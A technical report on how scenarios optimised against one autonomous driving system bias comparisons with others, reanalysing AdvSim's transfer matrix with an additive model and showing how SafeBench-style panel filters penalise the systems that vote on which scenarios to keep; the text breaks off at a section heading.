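# Comparing autonomous agents fairly when the adversarial tests were optimised against one of them

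## Why scenarios aimed at one agent distort a comparison

Adversarial testing evaluates an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a game-playing program or a software agent, by searching for situations in which it fails. Testers use it because serious failures are rare in ordinary use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, calculated from American road statistics for 2018 that there was one police-reported crash for every 0.48 million miles driven and one fatal crash for every 96 million. Finding out which of two cars is safer by driving them in ordinary traffic would therefore take a very long time. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, call validation by mileage infeasible. Testers instead search for critical scenarios, which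 are stretches of traffic that carry a potential risk of harm.

A search for adversarial scenarios runs against a particular agent, the system under test, whose quality the tester wants to measure. The tester controls the test agent, which may be another vehicle, an opponent or an attacker. Comparisons are distorted when testers search against one system, the source system, and then score a different one, the target system, on the scenarios they found. If car A is the source and car B is the target, both are scored on situations selected because A fails in them. Their scores therefore mix how good each car is with how closely the scenarios fit A.

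### How the search works

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the common structure of these searches. An algorithm proposes a disturbance, such as a sequence of movements for a nearby car. A simulator runs the system under test through it, and a cost function scores the danger. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, which is the closest the two vehicles came. A miss by two metres is more useful than a miss by twenty, because it suggests where to look next. The algorithm alters the disturbance, runs the simulation again and keeps whatever brought the vehicles closer, until it finds a failure or uses up its budget.

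Formally, the search looks for the disturbance x that minimises c(f(x)), where f maps a disturbance to a course of events and c is the cost function. The function f depends on the system under test, which Corso and colleagues hold fixed and omit from the notation. That is fine for a single system, but two systems A and B have separate functions, f_A and f_B, and the x that minimises the cost for A may be far from minimising it for B.

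The test agent can also be a trained policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, include the tested car's driving policy explicitly in the objective and choose the test agent's parameters to do that policy the most harm. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, point out that if the tested agent's policy stays fixed, training an opponent becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the tested agent as part of the environment. Chen and colleagues set up a lane change this way. The tested car has 300 metres and 30 seconds to move one lane to the left, and three surrounding cars are rewarded when it does badly. Those cars are also penalised for breaking traffic rules, since otherwise they may learn simply to ram it.

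Searches for adversarial scenes can take a lot of compute, which is one reason to reuse their results. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) attack planners that drive from camera images, so every trial against the real planner would need newly rendered video. They estimated that such a search would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. They reduced this to about 30 with a surrogate model, a stand-in for the planner built around a copy of its planning component. Rendering the fifty scenes they kept took another 70 GPU-hours, and all of those scenes were made for one planner.

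### Two meanings of "adaptive", and two kinds of loop

Chen and colleagues call their framework adaptive because the adversaries train on the tested car's behaviour. This training happens before the final test, and the tester can then freeze the trained adversaries and use them to test any car. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary that adapts during the test. At each time step, a generative traffic model recomputes the adversary's path in response to what the tested car has just done.

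A test agent that reacts to the car it meets is not necessarily fair to every car. A policy trained against car A and then frozen stops learning but still reacts, and it will react to car B with tactics that worked against car A. By contrast, simulated traffic can respond to every car by the same simple rule without anyone having fitted that rule to a particular car.

Whether the tested car and the surrounding traffic can react to each other depends on how the simulation loop is set up. In the open-loop task of *NuPlan* (2021), a driving benchmark built on recordings of human drivers, the system proposes a path at each time step and receives a score for it, but the path never moves the car. In a closed loop, the proposed path steers the car, and the system has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The other road users may still follow their recorded tracks, as they do in *DriveE2E* (2025),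 so only the tested car can react. In a full closed loop, the traffic can react too. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) does this for the other vehicles by moving them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, but its pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log.

Switching from open-loop to closed-loop testing can change how two systems rank, even with no adversary present. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) paired published open-loop and closed-loop scores for eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90. That is high, but the sample is small and some methods changed places. SafeDrive came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, where it was penalised for driving too slowly because of its caution. An older open-loop measure, distance from the human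 driver's path, showed no significant correlation with closed-loop results across seven methods. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) also reported that open-loop success comes partly at the expense of closed-loop driving. One reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop tests score a system in situations an expert driver reached, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that result from its own driving.

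Adversarial scenarios also distort the comparison if the tester stores the attack as a fixed trajectory, because it is aimed at where A would have been. If B brakes a second earlier than A, the attacking car cuts into empty road and B gets a clean run, even if B could not have handled a cut-in timed for it.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example of the distortion. A tester wants to compare a player who always plays rock with one who always plays scissors. The tester trains an opponent against the rock player, and it learns to play paper and wins every game. The tester then stops the training and runs the same opponent against the scissors player, where it loses every game. The scissors player looks far better only because the opponent was trained against the rock player.

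The result of the comparison depends on which player the opponent was trained against. If the tester had started from the scissors player, the opponent would have learned to play rock, beaten the scissors player every time and drawn every game with the rock player.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, provide an independent measure of players that always make the same move. They ran them against 43 programs in matches of 1,000 rounds, with a point gained for each win and lost for each defeat. Always playing rock averaged −610 points a match and always playing scissors averaged −648, so both are very weak and rock is slightly better. Against the frozen opponent, which always plays paper, scissors would finish 2,000 points ahead of rock, the widest gap the scoring allows.

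A better rating formula does not help if it still gives each player one number, because that number cannot record which opponents the player beats. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note that Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and so predicts even odds for every pairing, although the outcome of each pairing is certain.

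### Splitting a failure score into parts

Balduzzi and colleagues write an agent's score on a task as the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, plus a residual for whatever those averages leave unexplained. The same idea works for failures. Let F(s, t) be the failure rate of target t on scenarios optimised against source s. Then

F(s, t) = m + w(t) + d(s) + i(s, t)

where m is the overall average, w(t) is the general weakness of the target (its quality with the sign reversed), d(s) is the general difficulty of the scenarios, and i(s, t) is the interaction between source and target. The term i(A, A) is A's own-scenario excess: the failures A shows on scenarios built against it, beyond what its weakness and their difficulty predict.

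Suppose a search against A produces scenarios on which A fails 60% of the time and B fails 40%. Subtracting one from the other gives

F(A, A) − F(A, B) = [w(A) − w(B)] + [i(A, A) − i(A, B)].

The scenarios' general difficulty cancels, but two unknowns remain: the difference in weakness between the systems and the effect of fitting the scenarios to A. The 20-point gap could mean that A is weaker by 20 points and the fit contributes nothing, that the two systems are equally weak and the fit accounts for all 20, or that A is stronger by 10 points and the fit accounts for 30. Running ten times as many scenarios from the same search would measure the gap more precisely but would not separate these two effects.

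Suppose a second row covers scenarios optimised against B, on which system A fails 30% of the time and B fails 50%. A now looks better by 20 points, whereas before it looked worse by 20. The average difference is zero, so the two systems are equally weak, and both gaps come entirely from the interaction between the system tested and the system the scenarios were optimised against. A table with one row per source and one column per target is called a transfer matrix, and one exists for four driving systems attacked with the scenario generator AdvSim.

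"Equally weak" here means equally weak on average over these two sources, under the convention that the interactions cancel across them. Adding a third source could make one agent come out weaker. The searches also need comparable effort. A longer search against A may produce scenarios that are harder for every agent, which d(s) accounts for, but it may also tailor them more closely to A, which d(s) does not account for.

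The apparent size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose one system's failure rate rises from 1% to 10% between two sets of scenarios and another's rises from 10% to 55%. The increases are 9 and 45 percentage points, which suggests a large interaction, but the odds of failure rise elevenfold for both systems, so on that scale there is no interaction. If the system that fails more often on one set fails less often on the other, that is stronger evidence of an interaction, because no rescaling that preserves the systems' order within each set can remove the reversal.

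The size of the interaction seems to vary a good deal in practice. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes adversarial policies trained by reinforcement learning as tightly coupled to the agent they trained against, and possibly no challenge to another. Ding (2023), in *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*, lists transferability between systems among five requirements for generated scenarios. Seyam and colleagues retrained a planner called DiffusionDrive on fifty scenes aimed at it, and its collision rate on a separate benchmark fell by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. With fifty scenes aimed at a different planner, SparseDrive, the rate fell by only 6.7 points. This is a clear source-target interaction, but the experiment measured what a planner gains from training on the scenes, not how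 two planners would rank when tested on them.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests that adversarial scenarios do not always become less effective against a new target. The researchers kept a trained adversarial policy fixed and replaced the planner it faced. The policy's main success measure, which concerns responsibility for the failures it provokes, was 87.8% with a simplified version of the original planner and 86.0% with a planner of a different architecture. Because this measure concerns responsibility rather than frequency, the figures do not show that the planners fail equally often.

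### What the comparison is supposed to estimate

We have not yet defined "better". A comparison needs an estimand, the quantity the test is meant to estimate, and there are at least three reasonable candidates.

- **Failure rate in natural conditions.** This is the probability of failure when each disturbance occurs as often as it does in the world.
- **Failure rate on a stated set of hard cases.** The tester fixes the set, or a rule for drawing from it, and every system faces the same one.
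- **Worst case under a stated attacker.** This is the most harm an attacker can do, given what it may do, what it knows and its query budget, the number of tries it gets.

The definition should include the attacker's limits. A car allowed to ram at any speed can hit almost anything, so a worst case found that way would tell us little about either system. Finding failures, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, does not by itself estimate any of the three quantities, because a set of failures does not give a failure rate, and the worst failure found may not be the worst possible.

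Two systems can rank differently under natural conditions and on hard cases because the two failure rates weight the same weaknesses differently. Suppose 1% of trips include a dangerous cut-in. Car A fails in 10% of those trips and 0.01% of the rest, while car B fails in 2% of those trips and 0.2% of the rest. Over all trips, A fails about 0.11% of the time and B about 0.22%, so A is safer on the road, even though it fails five times as often as B on a test set of cut-ins.

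Pal and colleagues found something similar with two driving planners. On 25 scenes without an adversary, their new planner scored 84.65 and an older one 80.49. When an adversary cut in and braked, the new planner fell to 53.96 and the older one to 67.29. The result calls for caution because the researchers picked the scenes by hand, and the planners' rates of at-fault collisions under attack, 26% and 23%, differ by less than one of the 25 scenes. Still, nobody had trained the adversary against either planner beforehand, so a reversal like this can occur without a source system in the usual sense.

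The worst case can produce yet another order, since it ignores frequency altogether. Among the rock-paper-scissors programs of Lanctot and colleagues, one called PHASENBOTT averages 232 points a match against the population and another called SHOFAR averages 152. Against its most damaging opponent in the population, PHASENBOTT loses by 112 and SHOFAR by only 17. By that standard the best program of all is one that plays at random, which loses by about 1 point at worst and wins nothing much from anybody. (Exploitability proper, the gain available to the best possible opponent, would require looking beyond the 43 programs.)

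When B is the target, scenarios optimised against A are more useful for some of these estimands than for others. They give a natural failure rate only if the tester can apply importance weights, which correct for how much more often an event occurs in the test than in the world. They can serve as a set of hard cases if someone can justify the set without mentioning that A fails on it. For the worst case, they give only a lower bound on the harm to B, and that bound may be worthless. For example, the opponent that learned paper never beats the scissors player, who would lose all 1,000 rounds to rock.

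## Four driving systems tested on one another's worst cases

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) searched for dangerous traffic against each of four self-driving systems in turn, then ran all four systems on all four sets of scenarios. The systems are old now, so their scores matter little in themselves, but the experiment remains useful because the researchers published the full transfer matrix and each system's collision rate on the same scenes before the search altered them. These numbers let us estimate how much of a system's score comes from the scenarios having been optimised against it.

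### How AdvSim builds a scenario

The researchers started from 5,000 recordings of driving in North American cities, each 25 seconds long. In each recording, they looked for the six seconds in which the car interacted most with other traffic. They measured this by sampling paths the car could have taken and counting how many would have hit someone. Because of this selection, even the unaltered scenes are harder than average driving. The process gave 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation, and the collision rates below come from the validation scenes.

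In the main experiments, AdvSim changes the movement of one vehicle per scene, normally the one closest to the tested car. It can shift the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres in each direction, its speed by up to 5 metres per second and its heading by up to 45 degrees, and can then vary its acceleration and steering. Before searching, AdvSim samples 200,000 paths for the vehicle and discards any that leave the road, hit another road user or cross the human driver's recorded path at the moment the human was there. The search uses only the remaining paths, so the human's recorded path is free of collisions in every finished scenario.

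The altered traffic has to appear in the tested systems' sensor data. All four systems use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, so AdvSim edits the recorded LiDAR data. It removes each moved vehicle from its old position, fills in the background that the vehicle had hidden, inserts the vehicle at its new position and deletes whatever it now hides. The simulated points come from a simulator described in *LiDARsim* by Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020), who report that its output is very close to real LiDAR. An attack can therefore cause errors in perception as well as in planning. In one scenario, AdvSim changed the path of a bus, and the tested car hit a pedestrian.

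The system receives one second of data and returns a plan for the next five. AdvSim moves the car along that plan and everyone else along their own paths, then scores the outcome by adding a penalty for collisions to a penalty for departing from the human driver's path. Bayesian optimisation chooses the next alteration to try by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and picking an alteration whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. AdvSim tries 75 alterations per scene, the first 20 only to get the model started, and the highest-scoring one becomes the scenario.

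All of this is open loop: neither the car nor the surrounding traffic reacts to anything during the five seconds.

### The four systems

IL (imitation learning) is trained to copy human drivers. It predicts the car's future positions directly from sensor and map features and never compares candidate paths by their risk of collision.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019) introduced the planner NMP in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. NMP scores each place the car could be over the next few seconds, then picks the best-scoring path from a set of sampled paths. It also detects other road users and forecasts their movements, but it does not use these forecasts directly in planning, and the path it picks may contradict them.

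PLT, from *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), also chooses the path with the lowest cost. Its cost function is a sum of terms a person can interpret, including one for collisions with the predicted paths of other road users.

P3 also has interpretable terms. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the forecast paths of separate objects with a map of how likely each patch of road is to be occupied at each moment. An object that the sensors pick up only faintly still adds some planning cost, whereas a system that first decides what counts as an object may drop it.

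### The transfer matrix

Each cell gives the percentage of scenes in which the target system's plan led to a collision within five seconds. The bottom row gives the rates before AdvSim changed anything.

| Source system | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | **25.2** | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| NMP | 24.9 | **42.2** | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | **31.6** | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | **32.0** |
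| Original scenes | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |

The source system ranks last in all four adversarial rows. A tester who searched against any one of these systems and then ran the other three on the resulting scenarios would therefore conclude that the first system was the worst. P3 had the fewest collisions on the original scenes but has the most on scenarios built against it. The order of PLT and P3 reverses between the last two adversarial rows, with P3 ahead by 18.5 points in one and PLT ahead by 9.8 in the other. Rescaling the failure rates could not remove this reversal.

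When each system is tested on the scenarios optimised against it, all of them face a search with the same budget, which might seem fairer. On these results, shown in bold on the diagonal, IL comes first with 25.2% and NMP last with 42.2%, although IL was the worst system on the original scenes. Wang, Pun and colleagues compare systems on diagonal results when they observe that PLT is more robust to AdvSim scenarios than NMP.

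The diagonal estimates the harm that this attacker can do to each system in 75 tries, which is one version of the worst-case estimand. It is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and for IL it is too low, because IL collides 26.4% of the time in scenarios built against P3, slightly more often than in scenarios built against IL itself. Part of IL's good result on the diagonal may therefore come from a search that worked badly against it, though it is unclear why the search gained so little.

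The scenarios built against IL also make poor tests of other systems. PLT collides in 9.5% of them, compared with 12.1% of the original scenes, and P3 in 6.8% compared with 8.5%. Chance could explain such small drops, but so could the way the scenarios were built. The researchers had chosen the original scenes because their traffic left few safe paths. Moving the nearest vehicle to a position that causes problems for IL can take it out of another system's way.

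The supplement to *AdvSim* repeats the cross-test with a second measure, the distance in metres between each plan and where the human driver was after five seconds. On this measure the fit hardly transfers at all:

| Target system | Range over scenarios built against the other three | Scenarios built against the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| IL | 8.0 to 8.4 | 10.8 |
| NMP | 9.9 to 10.8 | 13.2 |
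| PLT | 5.2 throughout | 7.3 |
| P3 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6 |

PLT's distance from the human path is nearly the same on scenarios optimised against any of the other systems, but about 2 metres greater on scenarios optimised against PLT itself. Even so, neither PLT nor P3 ranks last on its own scenarios, because IL and NMP already stray much further from the human path. Whether such an increase changes a ranking depends on its size relative to the real gap between the systems. For collisions, the increase is large enough to change the ranking in every row.

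### Separating quality from fit

The split of the matrix below is this report's own calculation from the figures published by Wang, Pun and colleagues, who do not split it themselves.

Section 1 wrote the failure rate of target t on scenarios optimised against source s as m + w(t) + d(s) + i(s, t), where w is the target's weakness, d the scenarios' difficulty and i the interaction. With one number per cell there is no way to estimate a separate interaction for every pair and still have anything left over to judge the error. An assumption has to fill the gap. The one used here is that the interaction is zero wherever source and target differ, so that for those twelve cells

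F(s, t) = m + w(t) + d(s).

The fit excludes the four diagonal cells. The model then uses the fitted values of w and d to predict the rate each system would have on its own scenarios if they were not tailored to it. The own-scenario excess is the observed rate minus this prediction.

P3 will do as a worked example. The twelve off-diagonal cells add up to 215.4, so an average row or column of three cells adds up to 53.85. As a target, P3 totals 6.8 + 14.0 + 13.1 = 33.9, which is 19.95 below average. As a source, it totals 26.4 + 24.2 + 22.2 = 72.8, which is 18.95 above. For a four-by-four table without its diagonal, least squares gives

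w(P3) = (3 × (−19.95) + 18.95) / 8 = −5.1 points.

The second term corrects for leaving the unusually hard scenarios built against P3 out of P3's own total, which would otherwise make P3 look better than it is. The prediction for P3 on its own scenarios is half the sum of its two totals, less a sixth of the grand total: (33.9 + 72.8)/2 − 215.4/6 = 17.4%. The observed rate is 32.0%, so the excess is 14.6 points.

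The same steps for all four systems give these results:

| | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness as target, w (points) | +4.4 | +3.3 | −2.6 | −5.1 |
| Difficulty as source, d (points) | −5.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +4.6 |
| Predicted rate on own scenarios (%) | 17.0 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Observed rate on own scenarios (%) | 25.2 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Own-scenario excess (points) | 8.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 14.6 |

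The weakest and strongest systems, IL and P3, differ by 9.5 points, which is less than the average excess of 14.8 points from being the source. This explains the reversals in the matrix. When P3 is the source, its 14.6-point excess outweighs its 9.5-point advantage over IL, so it ranks below IL.

The corrected estimates rank the systems, from weakest to strongest, as IL, NMP, PLT and P3, the same order as on the original scenes. Sadat, Casas and colleagues found the same order in an earlier test of the four designs on 1,500 unaltered recorded scenes, where collision rates over a five-second plan were 12.29% for IL, 5.22% for NMP, 2.94% for PLT and 1.78% for P3. The earlier test supports this ranking but is not fully independent, because four of the *AdvSim* researchers had also worked on P3 and both tests were open loop. The trained systems also differed, since the two studies trained the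 perception part of PLT differently.

The matrix supports, with some confidence, only part of the corrected order: PLT and P3 are better than IL and NMP. The model's values for the twelve cells are off by at most 2.3 points. A collision rate of about 20% measured on 409 scenes has a standard error of about 2 points, so these errors are no bigger than chance would produce. They imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between any two weakness estimates. IL and NMP, 1.1 points apart, are therefore indistinguishable, and the 2.5-point difference between PLT and P3 is not decisive either. The excesses have larger standard errors, about 2.5 points each, but even the smallest excess is more than three times that.

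If the model adds effects on the log-odds scale instead of in percentage points, IL and NMP tie, while PLT and P3 keep their places. The excesses also become more alike, with being the source multiplying the odds of a collision by about 2.0 for IL, 2.4 for NMP and 2.6 for both PLT and P3. NMP's large excess in percentage points therefore comes partly from its higher starting rate.

The size of an excess also depends on the search method and its goal. Wang, Pun and colleagues compared five search methods against P3. A simple random search with 100 tries produced a collision rate of 14.7%, a genetic algorithm with 1,600 tries reached 23.3%, and Bayesian optimisation with 75 tries reached 28.5%. When the search maximised only discomfort and breaches of traffic rules, P3 collided in 9.0% of the resulting scenarios, barely more than the original 8.5%. A better search would therefore probably find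 an excess larger than 15 points.

The paper gives 28.5% in that comparison but 32.0% elsewhere for what looks like the same experiment, with identical figures on the other measures. If 28.5% is right, P3's excess falls to about 11 points and P3 moves ahead of PLT on the diagonal. The weakness estimates do not change, because the fit did not use that cell.

### Averages that leave out a system's own scenarios

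A simpler remedy than fitting a model is to drop the diagonal and average each system's collision rate over the scenarios built against the other three, so that no system is scored on scenarios optimised against it. The table below compares this average with the alternatives. Its last row gives the model's estimate for each system on scenarios of average difficulty, m + w(t).

| Collision rate (%) | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
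|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Own scenarios only | 25.2 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Average over all four sources | 24.4 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Average over the other three sources | 24.2 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Additive model | 22.4 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 12.8 |

Averaging over all four sources leaves a quarter of each system's excess in its score, which is enough to put NMP behind IL. Leaving out the scenarios built against each system removes the excess, but the systems are then scored on different tests. P3's score excludes the hardest set in the table, while IL's excludes the easiest.

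The size of this bias follows from the model. The difficulties d add up to zero across the four sources, so the three that a system does face add up to −d(t), and its average comes to

m + w(t) − d(t)/3.

The last term subtracts 1.5 points for P3 and adds 1.8 for IL, which widens the gap between them from 9.5 points to 12.9. It doesn't change the ranking in this table, but it could in another. Two equally good systems whose scenarios differed in difficulty as much as IL's and P3's would come out 3.3 points apart, and the one that produced the harder scenarios would look better.

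If stronger systems generally produce harder scenarios, this average will tend to exaggerate their lead. Wang, Pun and colleagues note that scenarios built against P3, the most robust system, transfer best. This is probably because the search can make a competent planner crash only by creating a situation that is difficult for nearly any planner, while a weak planner will fail because of its own flaws. But the evidence for this pattern comes from IL and P3. NMP and PLT, which fall between them, produced scenarios of about equal difficulty despite a 5.9-point difference in weakness.

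Adding systems shrinks the bias, because the divisor is one less than the number of systems. With eleven systems it would be a tenth of d(t). With only two, no correction is possible. Each system then has a single score on the other's scenarios, and the difference between those scores is

F(B, A) − F(A, B) = [w(A) − w(B)] + [d(B) − d(A)].

With only two systems, A and B, we can't tell whether A fails more often because it is weaker or because the scenarios built against B are harder. The additive model needs at least three systems, which leave only one spare cell for checking it, while the four in *AdvSim* leave five.

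### Retrained versions of the same system

Developers often compare a new version of a system with the old one, and they can mistake the same distortion for progress. Wang, Pun and colleagues retrained P3 with AdvSim scenarios added to its training data. Its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% on adversarial validation scenarios, but only from 8.5% to 7.3% on the original scenes.

The supplement reports how the retrained P3 and a retrained PLT did on each of the four sets of scenarios:

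| Target system | IL scenarios | NMP scenarios | PLT scenarios | P3 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT, standard | 9.5 | 14.5 | 31.6 | 22.2 |
| PLT, retrained | 7.3 | 12.9 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| P3, standard | 6.8 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 32.0 |
| P3, retrained | 5.3 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 17.7 |

Retraining helped everywhere, so some of the improvement is real. On scenarios built against other systems, P3 improved by about 2 points on average and PLT by between 3 and 4. On scenarios built against them, the two improved far more, by 14.3 and 17.3 points respectively. Their new rates there, 17.7% for P3 and 14.3% for PLT, are close to the 17.4% and 15.1% that the additive model predicts for the standard versions without the special fit.

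The systems may have learned to handle the kinds of situation that used to defeat them. Alternatively, the search may have tuned its scenarios to the old versions' particular plans, so that any retraining would have made the scenarios less effective. A comparison in the paper gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers also retrained P3 on difficult recorded scenes, without any AdvSim scenarios. Its rate on the adversarial scenarios still dropped to 21.1%, which is about three-quarters of the improvement achieved by training with them.

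The supplement appears to score old and new versions on the same scenarios, which were built against the old versions. If so, a fresh search against each retrained system, with the same 75 tries, would settle the matter. A rate that climbed back towards 30% would mean the search had found new weaknesses to replace the old.

### How far the result reaches

The additive model assumes that scenarios do extra harm only to the system they were built against, but systems of similar design may well share weaknesses. The matrix shows faint signs of this, all within the range of chance. PLT does 2.3 points worse on P3's scenarios than the model predicts, the largest miss of the twelve. Both systems plan with interpretable cost terms, and *AdvSim* gave them the same backbone network. IL and NMP, which both plan from the fused sensor and map features, also do slightly worse on each other's scenarios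 than predicted.

If the four systems formed two related pairs, their similarity would distort the ranking little, because each system would be penalised for one relative. If three were close variants and the fourth was unrelated, each variant would face two sets of scenarios that partly fit it and the fourth system would face none, so the model would overestimate the fourth system's quality.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the standard errors above are rough because they are calculated as if the sixteen cells were independent, although all of them come from altered versions of the same scenes. A record of which system collided in which scene would allow a better estimate, since it would show whether two systems fail in the same scenes.

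Later work gives only a partial check on the size of the excess. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an open-loop test on four newer systems that drive from camera images. They generated adversarial scenes, kept those in which one chosen system crashed (a panel filter with a single member), and ran the other three systems on those scenes. A substantial share of the scenes defeated the other systems too, so the newer designs also have weaknesses in common. But the chosen system fails on every one of these scenes by construction, so its score cannot be used to measure how closely a search fits scenarios to it. Cross-tests of driving policies from 2025 and 2026 cover more scenario generators.

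Open-loop testing is probably the most serious limitation. A car that replans several times a second might brake in time to avoid many of the collisions counted here, or steer into others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (Section 1) found that the open-loop collision measure on its own had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving scores. Their eight systems all scored close to the maximum on that measure, which leaves little room for a correlation, and the closed-loop score also rewards progress along the route. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 is a poor basis for assuming that a ranking by open-loop collisions would hold on the road.

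A test's fit to the system it was optimised against may also weaken once the car can react. In *Adv3D*, Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the shape of a nearby vehicle instead of its path, and tested two driving systems on 100 highway scenes. They optimised some shapes with the car following its recorded path (open loop) and others with the system driving (closed loop), then tested all of them in closed loop. For the first system, shapes optimised in open loop did not reduce average precision in detecting vehicles, which was 88.3% with them and 88.2% with the original shapes. Shapes optimised in closed loop lowered it to 80.1%. The open-loop shapes did not harm the second system's detection either, but they made its ride nearly as jerky as the closed-loop shapes did. An excess measured in open loop could therefore shrink a great deal in closed loop, or persist on some measures and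 vanish on others.

There is a little closed-loop evidence on the ranking of PLT and P3. Sadat, Casas and colleagues built 80 scenes in which one or two initially hidden vehicles cut across the car's route without giving way. P3 collided in 9.8% of the runs, and a variant that plans with forecast paths, as PLT does, collided in 18.5%. The hidden vehicles followed fixed paths. The researchers varied these vehicles' starting speeds and positions but did not search for failures of either system.

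## Test sets filtered by the systems they later rank

Scenarios optimised against one system tend to exploit weaknesses specific to that system, as the tests with AdvSim showed. One remedy is a panel filter, which runs every scenario on several systems and keeps only the scenarios that enough of them fail. This discards scenarios that exploit a quirk of the source system and do no harm to others. But if the panel systems also appear in the final ranking, the filter favours systems outside the panel, because it kept scenarios that panel systems had failed.

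### How SafeBench chose its scenarios

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is a platform for comparing self-driving systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers took eight dangerous situations from a US government catalogue of events that precede crashes, such as a cyclist emerging from behind an obstacle or another car running a red light, and designed ten routes for each. They then generated variants using AdvSim, two other optimisers and a rule-based grid search. Some of these generators need a driving system to search against, so the researchers trained a surrogate with SAC, a reinforcement learning method. Its only inputs were the distance to the next waypoint, the car's forward speed, its turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead.

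Xu and colleagues ran four driving algorithms on all 3,140 scenarios from the generators and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four collided. The algorithms were trained with different methods (DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO) and received the same inputs as the surrogate.

The main results rank only these four algorithms, on scenarios selected by their own collisions. One of them, SAC, differs from the surrogate only in the random seed used for training. An appendix adds seven versions that receive richer inputs, such as camera images, and were not used to select the scenarios.

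The filter had the sensible purpose of finding scenarios that are dangerous for many systems, not just the surrogate. Based on the rates Xu and colleagues give for each type of scenario, the surrogate collided in about 63% of the raw scenarios, 79% of the kept ones, and only about 100 of the 788 that the filter removed. Most of the discarded scenarios were therefore easy, and few were dangerous to the surrogate alone.

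### Why a vote counts against the voter

For any one system on the panel, A, the filter keeps a scenario regardless of A's result if two or more of the other three systems collide, and removes it regardless if none of them does. A's result matters only when exactly one of the others collides. Among those scenarios, the filter keeps every one in which A collides and removes every one in which A gets through safely.

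An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose four equally good systems each fail 30% of items, independently of one another, and the filter keeps items that at least two of them fail. From 1,000 items, the expected results for A are:

| Failures among the other three | Items | Items kept | Kept items that A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 441 | 132 | 132 |
| Two or three | 216 | 216 | 65 |
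| Total | 1,000 | 348 | 197 |

A fails 197 of the 348 kept items, or 57%, and so does each of the other voters. A fifth system of the same quality that had no vote fails only 30% of them, because its failures are unrelated to the votes. Even a system without a vote that fails half of all items would look better than the voters.

This example exaggerates the gap, because real systems tend to find the same items difficult. Suppose instead that every system fails 90% of the items in a hard quarter of the set and 10% of the rest, which still gives each a failure rate of 30% overall. After the same filter, a voter fails 85% of the kept items and an equally good outsider fails 79%, so the gap shrinks from 27 points to 6. At least two of the other three voters almost always fail a hard item, and usually none fails an easy one, so A's vote seldom decides whether an item is kept. If all systems failed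 the same items, there would be no gap.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, turned this argument into an identity that holds for any panel, any threshold and any mix of items. Suppose an outsider takes A's seat on the panel and the filter runs again. Let N be the number of items the filter kept when A voted, and y the share of the new set that A passes. Let e be the number of items that stayed only because A voted, and l the number that stay only because the outsider votes. Giving up its vote then raises A's pass rate by

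[e · y + l · (1 − y)] / N.

The formula holds because A failed all e items and passed all l items. Neither term can be negative, so a system's own vote can never improve its score. In the first example, e and l are both about 93, y is 0.7 and N is 348, which gives the same 27 points.

The identity holds only if the ranking uses the same results as the filter vote. If the tester runs A again after the filter, or ranks a relative of A instead, the new results may include failures on some of the l items and passes on some of the e items. The formula then no longer determines the sign of the effect, which has to be measured.

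### A rough estimate for SafeBench

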